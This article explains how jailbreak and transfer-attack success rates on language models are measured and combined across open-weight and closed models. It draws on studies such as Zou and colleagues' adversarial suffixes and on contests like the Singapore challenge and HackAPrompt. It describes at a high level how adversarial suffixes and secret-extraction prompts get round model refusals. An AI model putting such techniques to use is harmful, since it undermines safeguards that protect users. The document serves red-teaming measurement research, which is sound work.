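# Combining attack results across open-weight and closed AI models, and judging whether an attack transfers

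## What does it mean for an attack to transfer between models?

Companies that release AI language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Researchers try jailbreaks themselves to test how well the refusals hold, which is called red teaming. A typical study tries several of these attacks on several models. Some of the models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, inspect and modify their parameters. Others are closed, which means that the parameters are private and users reach the model through its provider's service. An attack transfers when an attacker develops it on one model, the source model, and it also works on a different one, the target model.

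The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR). Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of red teaming, write it as

ASR = (I(Q₁) + I(Q₂) + …) / |D|

where D is the set of test requests, each Q is the attacking input for one request, and I is 1 if the model complied and 0 if it did not. A judge has to settle each of those ones and zeros, and the judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. As Lin and colleagues note, practice varies: some studies look for stock phrases of apology in the reply, while others ask a language model whether the attack succeeded. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak research, define the judge as a function of the model's reply and the original request. They leave out the attacker's rewritten prompt, because rewriting can disguise what the attacker wanted. So a success rate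 belongs to a combination of attack, model, set of requests and judge, and a change in any of them can move it.

### From image classifiers to language models

The idea of transfer comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks. For each of six classifiers of handwritten digits, they altered images until the classifier got every one wrong, then tested those images on the other five, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. When the networks had been trained on separate halves of the data, the rates fell to between 5.1% and 8.2%, though stronger alterations raised them to between 22% and 50%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial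 Examples*, attributed such errors to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If an attacker changes each of n pixels by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight, and the average weight has size m, the weighted sum shifts by εmn, which is large when the image has many pixels. They also found that transfer rates depended on which network the images were made against. Images made against an ordinary network caused 19.6% errors on a network hardened against such images, while images made against the hardened network caused 40.9% errors on the ordinary one. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model on the answers to 800 queries and attacked it, and classifiers on Amazon's and Google's platforms mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting inputs. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*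 (2016) found that attacking several networks at once also helped. The image service Clarifai.com gave a label close to the one the attacker wanted for 18% of images made this way, compared with 2% of those made against a single network.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran an automated search on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight chat models, for a suffix, a string of text that makes a model comply when a user appends it to a harmful request. They then attached their suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to five closed models not used in the search. Transfer improved during the first half of a search run and then began to decline, which they took as a possible sign that the suffix was overfitting to its source models.

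Their results form a table with one row for each attack and one column for each target:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the request alone) | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success if any of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

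The Vicuna suffix beats the single suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco on GPT-4 but is far behind it on Claude 1. Which attack is stronger overall therefore depends on the method used to combine results across models.

The columns also differ in how success was counted. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give one fixed reply to each input, but they drew eight replies from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of the eight complied. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions from success rates rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or on measurements of low validity. Comparing the PaLM-2 column with the others is a small example of an apples-to-oranges comparison.

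### What stays the same when the model changes

Authors who write that an attack "works on many models" may mean any of several things. The strictest is that one fixed prompt, reused word for word, succeeds on each target. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, call this one-shot transfer. (In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) the same term has a slightly different sense: the attacker gets no feedback from the target and so cannot adjust anything.)

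A looser claim is that the attacker carried over a whole batch of candidate prompts and at least one of them worked. Sabbaghi and colleagues call this multi-shot transfer. At their default settings, the search produces 16 prompts in each of 15 rounds, or 240 candidates per request. Counting success this way greatly raises the reported rate. With Llama-2-7B as the source, GPT-4o complied with 34% of requests under one-shot transfer and 94% under multi-shot. Both figures measure transfer, because the attacker did not alter any prompt in response to the target. But the 94% figure assumes an attacker who can fail up to 239 times on a single request and can recognise a success, so comparing it with another study's one-shot figure would exaggerate the attack's advantage.

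Rerunning a method from scratch against each target does not test whether an attack transfers. Sabbaghi and colleagues list their transfer results next to those of PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's replies. PAIR reached 62% on GPT-4o, but this was a direct attack, since PAIR developed its prompts against GPT-4o itself. The figure is good evidence that the method works well on GPT-4o, and similar figures for other models would show that it works well on many models. None of these figures would show whether a prompt that PAIR found on GPT-4o works on any other model.

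Transfer is also separate from universality. A universal attack works on many different requests, whether on one model or several. Zou and colleagues tested for universality on one model at a time. They tuned a suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others, and it worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and, in a separate run, on 84% with Llama-2-7B. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead made each prompt for a single request and then tested it across models. Older terms can confuse the two properties, because *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) uses "cross-model universality" for what most researchers now call transfer. One pattern of pixel changes in that work, computed on a network named VGG-19, fooled every other network in the test on more than 53% of images. The paper calls an attack that works across both images and networks "doubly-universal", but the term did not catch on.

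### What the attacker can see

A model is open-weight if its developer has published its parameters and closed if not. The terms white-box and black-box describe a particular attacker's access to the model. Xu and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the target's parameters, gradients and architecture, and a black-box attacker as one who can only send inputs and read outputs.

People often treat the distinction between open and closed models as the same as the one between white-box and black-box access. Lin and colleagues define a black-box model as one that attackers can reach only through a provider's interface, which is close to a definition of a closed model. Sabbaghi and colleagues write of "open-source (white-box) and proprietary (black-box) models". This shorthand is usually harmless, since attackers who can download a model tend to do so. But Sabbaghi and colleagues'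 own section on black-box models includes a transfer attack on Llama-3.1-405B, whose parameters Meta had published. Conversely, a company's staff may have white-box access to a model that is closed to everyone else. Xu and colleagues avoid the confusion by recording separately, for each of the ten models in their benchmark, whether it is open or closed and how it is accessed.

The distinction matters in practice when the target's identity is hidden. If the organisers of a contest run an open-weight model behind a plain interface and withhold its name, the model is a black box to contestants, because they don't know which parameters to download. A contestant who guessed the model's identity could download a copy and become a white-box attacker, although the model itself would not have changed. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with deepfake detectors,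 which are programs that flag artificial images. The targets used two well-known network designs, but under the experiment's rules the attacker knew nothing about them and could not query them until the final image was ready. The attacker did have full access to three other detectors.

Black-box access also varies in degree, so a black-box success rate is hard to interpret without the number of queries used. Korgialas and colleagues allow no queries during development, while Xu and colleagues let the attacker observe the target's refusals and adapt. Papernot and colleagues fall between the two. They built their attack on a substitute model, so it counts as a transfer attack, but they trained the substitute on 800 of the target's answers.

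### Three measures of transfer

Suppose an attacker develops 100 prompts on a source model. Of these, 60 succeed on the source and 24 succeed on the target, including 20 that succeed on both.

| | Succeeds on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on source | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Fails on source | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The success rate on the target is 24 out of 100, or 24%. Xu and colleagues call this cross-model transferability, and it is the figure that matters most to whoever runs the target. An attacker who has just found a prompt that works on the source will care more about how often such prompts also work on the target, which is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The success rate is 60% on the source, 36 percentage points higher than on the target.

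These numbers measure different things, and a reader cannot always derive one from another. The 24% and the 36 points can be calculated from the totals for each model, but the 33% requires a record of what each prompt did on both. With the same totals, the number of prompts that work on both models could be anything from 0 to 24, so the rate among source successes could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If a study publishes only the two success rates, this rate remains unknown. In the example, 33% of the prompts that worked on the source also worked on the target, compared with 10% (4 out of 40) of those that failed on the source, so success on the source was a useful predictor of success on the target. With a smaller overlap, it might have had no predictive value.

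The gap in success rates alone doesn't show whether an attack transfers. An attack that drops from 100% to 64% and one that drops from 36% to zero both lose 36 points, but the first still works on most requests and the second doesn't transfer at all.

Xu and colleagues also define a transfer ratio, the target rate divided by the source rate, which here is 24/60, or 0.40. It is easy to confuse with the 33%, but it also counts the four prompts that worked on the target but never on the source, and unlike a true share, it can exceed 1.

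These differences mattered little in research on image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues altered their images until the source got all of them wrong, and Papernot and colleagues, when they compared classifiers of the same type, tuned their attacks until the source got nearly all of them wrong. When the source rate is 100%, the success rate on the target equals the rate among source successes, and the gap is 100% minus that rate. Attacks on language models often fail on their own source, so one measure doesn't determine the others, and an author has to specify which one a figure represents.

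Every version also needs a baseline. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of Zou and colleagues' requests when they added nothing and 29.1% when they added their single suffix, so the suffix raised compliance by about 21 points. Sometimes the baseline accounts for nearly all of the errors or compliance measured. In one of the pairings that Szegedy and colleagues tested, a classifier mislabelled 22.7% of images altered to fool a different, simple classifier, but it had already mislabelled 21.2% of the same images before they were altered.

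## How are success rates on several models combined into one score?

Several formulas can combine an attack's success rates on different models into one score. Suppose attack A succeeds on 90%, 80% and 70% of requests on three open-weight models and 10% on a closed one. Attack B succeeds on 50% of requests on each open-weight model and 40% on the closed one.

| Score | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
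| Plain average | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Pooled rate, 100 attempts on each model | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Pooled rate, 100 attempts on each open-weight model and 600 on the closed one | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Geometric mean | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| Harmonic mean | 29.0% | 47.1% |
| Minimum | 10% | 40% |
| Share of models with a rate of at least 60% | 75% | 0% |
| Share of models with a rate of at least 40% | 75% | 100% |
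| Share of requests that succeed on every model | 0–10% | 0–40% |
| Share of requests that succeed on at least one model | 90–100% | 50–100% |

A has the higher plain average, B has the higher harmonic mean and minimum, and their geometric means are almost equal. The last two rows are ranges because per-model rates don't show which requests succeeded on which models. None of these formulas gives a model extra weight for being closed or open-weight.

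### Plain average and pooled rate

The plain average adds up the rates p₁ to pₙ on the n models in the target list and divides by n:

plain average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The plain average of the models' success rates is the chance that an attack succeeds when a model is picked at random, and then a request. Benchmarks that score language models on many tasks usually average their results in the same way. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls the plain average the default in prominent benchmarks such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU.

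The main weakness of averaging is that a gain on one model offsets an equal loss on any other. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* works out the easiest way for a developer to reach the top of a ranking based on averages, which is to train the model on the tasks that offer the largest gains until the total gain equals the deficit in the average multiplied by the number of tasks. The same arithmetic applies to attacks. B trails A by an average of 15 points, or 60 points over four models, so raising B's rate from 50% to 70% on each of the three open-weight models would close the gap without any progress on the closed one.

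An average may also be far from the result on most of the models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, both as written and in versions altered by known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The mean increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave unsafe replies less often under attack. If each model counts equally, the mean change for the five larger models works out to about zero, so the 7.57-point average describes neither group well.

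An average can therefore change because the list of target models has changed. An earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark found an increase of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the later version's lower figure as direct evidence of safer models, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

The mix of models on the list affects the score even when the list stays fixed. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 methods for making transfer attacks on image classifiers and scored each method by its plain average over all targets. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the targets were 14 ordinary networks and three hardened by training on attacked images. Each network had the same weight, so the ordinary ones together counted for more than four times as much as the hardened ones. An attack that always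 fooled the ordinary networks and never the hardened ones would have scored 82%.

Authors also have to say which results went into an average. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) averages the success rates of eight attacks on three models, and reports means of 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8% under three different judging procedures. Including requests sent without any attack lowers these means to 62.1%, 17.9% and 24.7%. The judging procedure had a much larger effect than this choice, and it changed which attack ranked first. PAP, for example, ranked first under one procedure with a mean of 52.7%, but its mean under another was only 6.7%.

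The pooled rate starts from counts instead of rates. With s successes in t attempts on each model,

pooled rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

The pooled rate is the chance that an attempt drawn at random from the whole study succeeded. If every model receives the same number of attempts, it equals the plain average. Otherwise it weights each model by its number of attempts, even if the researchers chose that number only because one model was cheaper to query than another. With 100 attempts on each open-weight model, A scores higher than B as long as the closed model receives fewer than 300. At 300 they tie at 45%, and above that B scores higher.

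A bigger problem arises when attacks divide their attempts differently among the models. Suppose a third attack, C, scores 80%, 70%, 60% and 5%, which is worse than A on every model. If the researchers try C 100 times on each model, its pooled rate is 53.75%. If they try A 100 times on each open-weight model and 600 times on the closed one, A's pooled rate is 33.3%. C appears much stronger than A only because a larger share of C's attempts went to models that are easier to attack.

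*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed successes by total attempts and counts each disguised version of a request as a separate attempt. Two of its three targets faced four families of attack, but Fable 5.1 faced only two, so the study adds a comparison limited to the attacks all three faced. Even a fair total can hide large differences between models. For example, one simple persuasion attack succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5.

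### Harmonic mean

The harmonic mean divides the number of models by the sum of the reciprocals of the rates:

harmonic mean = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

The reciprocal of an attack's success rate is the average number of attempts an attacker needs for each success, if every attempt uses a new, randomly chosen request. With attack A, one success on each model takes about 1.1, 1.25 and 1.4 attempts on the open-weight models and 10 on the closed one, or 13.8 in total. With B the total is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2.5 = 8.5. Four successes in 13.8 attempts is 29%, and four in 8.5 is 47%, which are the two harmonic means. So the harmonic mean is the attacker's overall success rate when they want the same number of successes on every model, while the plain average assumes the same number of attempts on each.

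The lowest rate affects the harmonic mean most, because the attacker makes most attempts on the most resistant model. If A improved from 90% to 100% on its best model, its harmonic mean would rise by only 0.2 points. If it improved from 10% to 20% on the closed model, the harmonic mean would rise from 29.0% to 45.5%. Either improvement would add 2.5 points to the plain average.

If an attack's success rate on any model is zero, its harmonic mean is usually set to zero. The reciprocal 1/0 is undefined, but the harmonic mean approaches zero as any one rate does. An attack that always works on three models and never on the fourth therefore scores the same as one that never works. In Zou and colleagues' results, for example, the better of the two Vicuna suffixes never worked on Claude 2, so its harmonic mean over the five closed models is zero, although its plain average is 20.6%.

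When the success rate on one model is near zero, a single success can change the harmonic mean a lot. An attack that succeeds on all 50 requests on two models and on none of 50 on a third has a harmonic mean of zero, but one success on the third model raises it to 5.8%. A lucky reply or a judge's mistake could therefore change a ranking, which is part of the wider problem of sampling error.

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, argued for the harmonic and geometric means for a different purpose, ranking language models on several tasks. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores. It penalises low scores less than the harmonic mean does, but it also falls to zero if any score is zero. When they recalculated four leaderboards with both means, the human results moved from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. The order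 stayed the same on XTREME and XGLUE, where the gaps between models were larger.

They also called the plain average the worst choice for summarising rates, which is too strong a claim for attack success rates. The classic argument for the harmonic mean concerns speeds. A car that covers equal distances at 60 and 20 km/h averages 30 km/h, the harmonic mean, because it spends three times as long at the lower speed. If it spent equal time at each speed, it would average 40 km/h, the plain average. Similarly, the right average for success rates depends on whether the attacker makes equal numbers of attempts on each model or needs equal numbers of successes from each.

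Shavrina and Malykh also mention that some means can't handle zero or negative values. This matters for studies that subtract a baseline, because the result is negative whenever a model complies less often under attack than without it. Three of Maple and colleagues' eight models had negative results. A harmonic or geometric mean of such differences wouldn't make sense, but a plain average can include them.

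### The Singapore challenge

The Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs (2024), organised by AI Singapore and the CyberSG R&D Programme Office, ranked its contestants by harmonic mean. The attack track ran from July to September 2024 and drew 111 teams, of which 32 beat the organisers' baseline, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *2024 Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs (Track 1)* (2024).

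*Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams tried, in the first round (Track 1A), to elicit 50 forbidden behaviours from three models. The organisers disclosed two of the models, the open-weight Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, and kept the third secret. Each team submitted one prompt per behaviour, which the organisers sent to all three models. They called these prompts "universal" because each had to work on every model, though it targeted only one behaviour. A language model, which the organisers also kept secret, judged the replies.

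During the contest, a public leaderboard showed each team's success rates on the two disclosed models and the harmonic mean of those two rates. The final ranking used the harmonic mean over all three models. To illustrate the rule, the organisers gave the example of a team that elicits 40 of the 50 behaviours on Llama-2, 10 on Vicuna and 25 on the undisclosed model:

3 / (1/0.80 + 1/0.20 + 1/0.50) = 3 / 8.25 ≈ 0.36

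The plain average of the same rates is 0.50. The rule gave teams a strong reason not to concentrate on the disclosed models. A team with a 100% success rate on those two models and 0% on the third would have had a plain average of 0.667, just below the tenth-place team's 0.673, but a harmonic mean of zero.

The ten best teams went on to Track 1B, where they submitted their attack software and the organisers ran it on 35 further behaviours that the teams had not seen. There were again three target models, but this time the organisers disclosed only Llama-2-7b-chat. Da Best Team's entry elicited 21 of the 35 behaviours on one undisclosed model and 25 on the other but, surprisingly, only 4 on Llama-2, the one target the team had known about. Its success rates of 0.60, 0.71 and 0.11 gave a harmonic mean of 0.25, compared with a plain average of 0.48.

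Using the harmonic mean instead of a plain average hardly affected the published rankings. Plain averages would have put the seven teams listed for Track 1B in the same order. The same holds for the top ten in Track 1A, except that sixth and seventh place would have tied at 0.773. None of those ten teams had a rate below 0.60 on any model, and the harmonic mean stays close to the plain average when the rates are similar. In Track 1B, Da Best Team had very uneven rates but would have come last under either formula.

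Changing the judge made more difference. Five human reviewers scored the top five teams from Track 1B to settle the prizes. DeepAttack stayed first, but Safety_LLM_Astar, with an average of 0.842, overtook ModelCrackers, with 0.820, for second place. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1* (2024) lists the winners in the new order. The reviewers also disagreed with each other. Four gave DeepAttack the highest score of the five teams, between 0.91 and 0.95, while the fifth gave it the lowest, 0.52. For the second half of the contest in early 2025, AI Singapore invited defences that would work on three models (*Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs*).

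### Minimum

The minimum is an attack's lowest success rate on any model in the list. It is useful to someone who doesn't know which of the models the attack will be used on and wants a rate that it reaches on all of them. The minimum is 10% for A and 40% for B.

The best-known contest to compute both a total and a minimum was a 2017 contest on image classifiers at NIPS, a machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google Brain ran it. Some teams submitted programs that altered images, and others submitted classifiers meant to withstand the changes. The attackers didn't know which classifiers they would face and couldn't test their images on them. In the final round, the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 new images and gave the altered images to the classifiers.

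An attack earned one point each time it fooled a classifier on an image. It earned nothing if it failed or if it didn't produce the image within the time limit. The organisers then divided the points by the number of classifiers multiplied by the number of images:

score = total points / (classifiers × images)

Since every classifier faced the same images, this pooled rate was also the plain average over classifiers. After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues calculated a worst-case score for each attack, the lowest rate at which it fooled any one classifier. These are the five best entries among the attacks that only had to produce a wrong label of any kind:

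| Team | Score used for ranking | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |

TSAIL won by less than half a percentage point, but its lowest score on any classifier was much worse than Sangxia's, which was the highest minimum of all 91 entries. Ranking by the minimum would have put Sangxia first and moved toshi_k from fifth to second among these five. The official ranking rewarded success across all the classifiers, but Sangxia's attack was stronger for someone worried about whichever classifier was hardest to fool.

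The minimum reflects only the lowest rate. An attack that scored 10% on all four models in the running example would tie with A, although A does far better on three of them. Adding a model can lower the minimum but never raise it, so minimums from lists of different lengths are hard to compare. If every attack fails completely on at least one model, all the minimums are zero and can't be used to rank the attacks. This happened in the part of the 2017 contest where attackers had to produce a particular wrong label. Every attack had a worst-case score of zero, including the winner, which fooled the classifiers 40% of the time overall.

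### Counting models or requests

Another approach is to choose a threshold and report the share of models on which the attack reaches it. This suits a reader who knows what counts as a serious failure and wants to know how many models have one. At a threshold of 60%, A passes on three of the four models and B on none. At 40%, A still passes on three but B passes on all four. At 50%, they tie at three each if exactly 50% counts as a pass. Researchers who set the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that favours the attack they prefer.

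A threshold also discards differences between results on the same side of it. Maple and colleagues, for example, grade a model by dividing its rate of unsafe replies by that of a reference model. Unless the model earns the top grade, which requires a rate of at most 0.1%, a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair" and anything higher earns "Poor". A rise from 1.4 to 1.6 therefore lowers the grade, but a much larger rise from 1.6 to 2.9 does not. Because the thresholds are relative, using a different reference model could also change a grade even if the graded model's replies stayed the same.

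The remaining two scores count requests. One is the share of requests that succeed on every model, which indicates how much of the attack's success is common to the whole list. It can't exceed the lowest per-model rate, so it is at most 10% for A and 40% for B. The exact figure depends on how much the successes overlap. If success on each model were independent of success on the others, about 5% of requests would succeed on all four models with either attack. If every request that worked on a more resistant model also worked on the less resistant ones, the share would be 10% for A and 40% for B.

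*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested 100 harmful behaviours on ten models and found that 19 succeeded on all ten, 79 on eight or more and 3 on five or fewer. Counting only the behaviours that succeeded on every model gives a score of 19%, even though most behaviours failed on no more than two models. Adding models can only lower this score or leave it unchanged, and one very resistant model can bring it to zero. Because the score counts behaviours rather than prompts, it doesn't show that any single prompt worked on all ten models.

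The share of requests that succeed on at least one model matters for an attacker who wants an answer and doesn't care which model it comes from. This share is at least as high as the best per-model rate, so at least 90% for A and 50% for B. If successes on different models were independent, it would be 99.5% for A and 92.5% for B. Adding models never lowers the share, and a single model with no effective safeguards is enough to bring it to 100%, so it is a poor measure of how well the attack works on any particular model.

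Researchers apply the same idea to the settings of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure called Union Coverage, the share of prompts that lead to an unsafe reply under at least one of the tested settings. It also proposes measuring how far the best setting's success rate is above the mean for all settings, so that readers can tell whether the best result is typical. If a study counted a request as a success when any combination of four models and three settings worked, each request would have twelve chances to succeed, which would raise the rate in the same way as multi-shot transfer.

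## Should closed models count for more than open-weight ones?

Any average over open-weight and closed models gives the closed models some weight, even if the researchers never chose that weight. In a study of seven open-weight models and two closed ones, a plain average gives each model a weight of one ninth, so the closed models get 22% of the total weight. With two open-weight models and seven closed ones, the closed models would get 78%.

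These implicit weights shift whenever researchers add a model. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents IAU-FOA, an attack that alters images to make AI models describe something other than what a person sees in them. The attack averaged 86.3% on six open-weight models and 75.0% on six closed ones, for a plain average of 80.6% over all twelve. In an August 2026 test on five newer closed models, it averaged 66.7%. A plain average over all 17 models would be 76.5%, lower partly because the attack was less effective on the newer models and partly because the closed share of the list rose from 50% to 65%. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting a separate average for each set of models.

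Few authors mention their implicit weights. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models connected to outside tools, is an exception. It states that its formula weights every attack variant and every repetition equally.

### Group-balanced and weighted averages

A weighted average multiplies each model's success rate by a weight before adding the results:

weighted average = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

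No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. In a plain average every weight is 1/n. In a group-balanced average, the open-weight models share half of the total weight and the closed models share the other half:

group-balanced average = (mean rate on open-weight models + mean rate on closed models) / 2

With seven open-weight models and two closed ones, each open-weight model then has 7.1% of the weight and each closed model has 25%, or three and a half times as much. Researchers can also choose a split other than half and half. If w is the weight on the closed group,

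score = (1 − w) × open-weight mean + w × closed mean

Attack A from the running example averages 80% on open-weight models and 10% on closed ones, while attack B averages 50% and 40%. If those group means stayed the same on longer target lists, the scores would be:

| Target list and formula | Weight on closed models | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight and two closed, plain average | 22% | 64.4% | 47.8% |
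| Seven open-weight and two closed, group-balanced average | 50% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Two open-weight and seven closed, plain average | 78% | 25.6% | 42.2% |

Attack A leads by about 17 points in the first row and trails by about 17 in the last, although neither attack's results against either group have changed.

Group balancing prevents researchers from diluting the results on closed models by testing more open-weight ones, but it also gives each model in a small group more weight. If a study includes only one closed model, half of the score depends on that model, including any lucky replies or judging mistakes in its results.

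### The break-even weight

Authors don't have to defend a particular weight. They can instead report the weight at which the ranking changes. A leads B by 30 points on open-weight models and trails it by 30 on closed ones, so A's overall lead is (1 − w) × 30 − w × 30, which is zero when w is 0.5. In general, if A is ahead on open-weight models and B is ahead on closed ones,

break-even weight = A's lead on open-weight models / (A's lead on open-weight models + B's lead on closed models)

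For A and B, the break-even weight is 30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5, so B ranks higher if closed models get more than half of the weight, and A ranks higher if they get less. If B's lead on closed models were only 5 points, the break-even weight would be 30/35, or about 0.86, and B would rank first only if closed models got more than 86% of the weight. Studies that combine the two groups should report the break-even weight so that readers can see how much the ranking depends on the weights, whichever weight they would choose themselves.

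The same calculation works for any two groups of models. In the first round of the Singapore challenge that Jia and colleagues describe, the team ModelCrackers averaged 93% on the two disclosed models and 88% on the undisclosed one. ARedTeam averaged 86% and 90%. The two teams tie when the undisclosed model has a weight of 7 / (7 + 2), or 0.78. A plain average of the three models gives it a weight of one third, so ModelCrackers leads by about 4 points.

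However, a small change in results can shift the break-even weight a lot. Each team sent 50 prompts to the undisclosed model, so ARedTeam's two-point lead on it comes from a single forbidden behaviour. If ARedTeam had succeeded once more on that model, the break-even weight would have fallen to 0.64. With one fewer success, it would have tied with ModelCrackers there, and ModelCrackers would have been ahead overall at every weight below 1.

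If one attack leads in both groups, it leads under any weighting, so there is no break-even weight to report. In the image study by Jia and colleagues, all eight attacks rank in the same order on the six open-weight models as on the six closed ones, so no weighting of the two group averages would reorder them. The weights would still affect the combined score, which for IAU-FOA could be anything from 75.0% to 86.3%.

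The weight given to each model within a group can also matter. One of the eight attacks, MPCAttack, beats another, M-Attack-v2, by 58.9% to 53.7% on the closed models, but its whole lead comes from Google's two Gemini models. On the other four, made by OpenAI and Anthropic, both attacks average about 55%.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) further divides closed models into standard models and "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. A third group requires choosing two weights instead of one, so there is no longer a single break-even number. In this case, the split accounts for little of the variation. At the most permissive threshold for success, the paper's own attack averaged 85.2% on the standard models and 81.8% on the thinking ones, while its rates on individual standard models ranged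 from 72.3% to 94.2%.

### Weights in contests and leaderboards

The HackAPrompt contest doubled the points for attacks on ChatGPT. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, report that more than 2,800 people took part. They had to make a model produce a set phrase or reveal a hidden key in ten challenges, and for each challenge they could choose ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), GPT-3 or FlanT5-XXL. The score for a successful prompt was

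score = m × d × (L − length of the prompt in tokens)

where d is the difficulty of the challenge, from 1 to 10, and m is 2 for ChatGPT and 1 for the other two models. L is a constant, which Schulhoff and colleagues give as 100,000 in their formula but as 10,000 in their worked example.

The organisers doubled the score for attacks on ChatGPT because it had been harder to attack in their tests before the contest, not because it was closed. GPT-3 was also closed, but it had the same multiplier as FlanT5-XXL, an open-weight model.

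Unlike a weight in an average, the multiplier could also influence which models contestants attacked, because they chose their own targets. With L at 10,000, a 4,000-token prompt that succeeded on ChatGPT would outscore even the shortest successful prompt on either of the other models. Contestants sent 276,506 practice prompts to ChatGPT, 227,801 to FlanT5-XXL and only 55,854 to GPT-3, although the organisers had expected GPT-3, the default option, to be the most popular. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the ChatGPT bonus and a separate $2,000 prize for attacks on FlanT5-XXL. A pooled rate over these prompts would give ChatGPT 49% of the weight, largely because of the contest's rules. Success rates were 7% for ChatGPT and GPT-3 and 8% for FlanT5-XXL, but contestants decided which challenges to try on which model, so these similar rates don't show that the three were equally hard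 to attack.

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, used the results themselves to measure difficulty. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, explain that teams built defences to stop GPT-3.5 or the open-weight Llama-2-70B from revealing a secret string, and then tried to break each other's defences. Every defence began with a value of 1, and the organisers multiplied that value by 0.85 for each team that broke it:

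value after n breaks = 0.85ⁿ

A defence kept 44% of its original value after five teams had broken it, and 20% after ten. An attacking team earned 1,000 points for extracting the secret in its first chat with a defence, and 50 fewer for each further chat it needed. The first three teams to succeed also earned a bonus of up to 200 points. The organisers then multiplied the total by the value of the defence. A team that broke a defence first, in three chats, would have 1,100 points before this step and about 795 after it if one other team also succeeded. Because the organisers kept updating the values, a team could lose points after it had finished, when others broke the same defences. *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin, 2024) describes the multiplier as a way to normalise points between simple and complex defences.

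The rule was the same for both models, and six of the seven top defences used Llama-2, the open-weight one. Hestia, one of the winning teams, explained that GPT-3.5 was less likely to discuss the secret, but when it did, it could follow complicated instructions to disguise the secret and get it past the filters. Llama-2 complied more easily but usually changed the secret only slightly, so the filters caught it. If the organisers had assumed the closed model was harder to attack and set a higher weight for it in advance, they would have given extra points for attacks on the wrong model.

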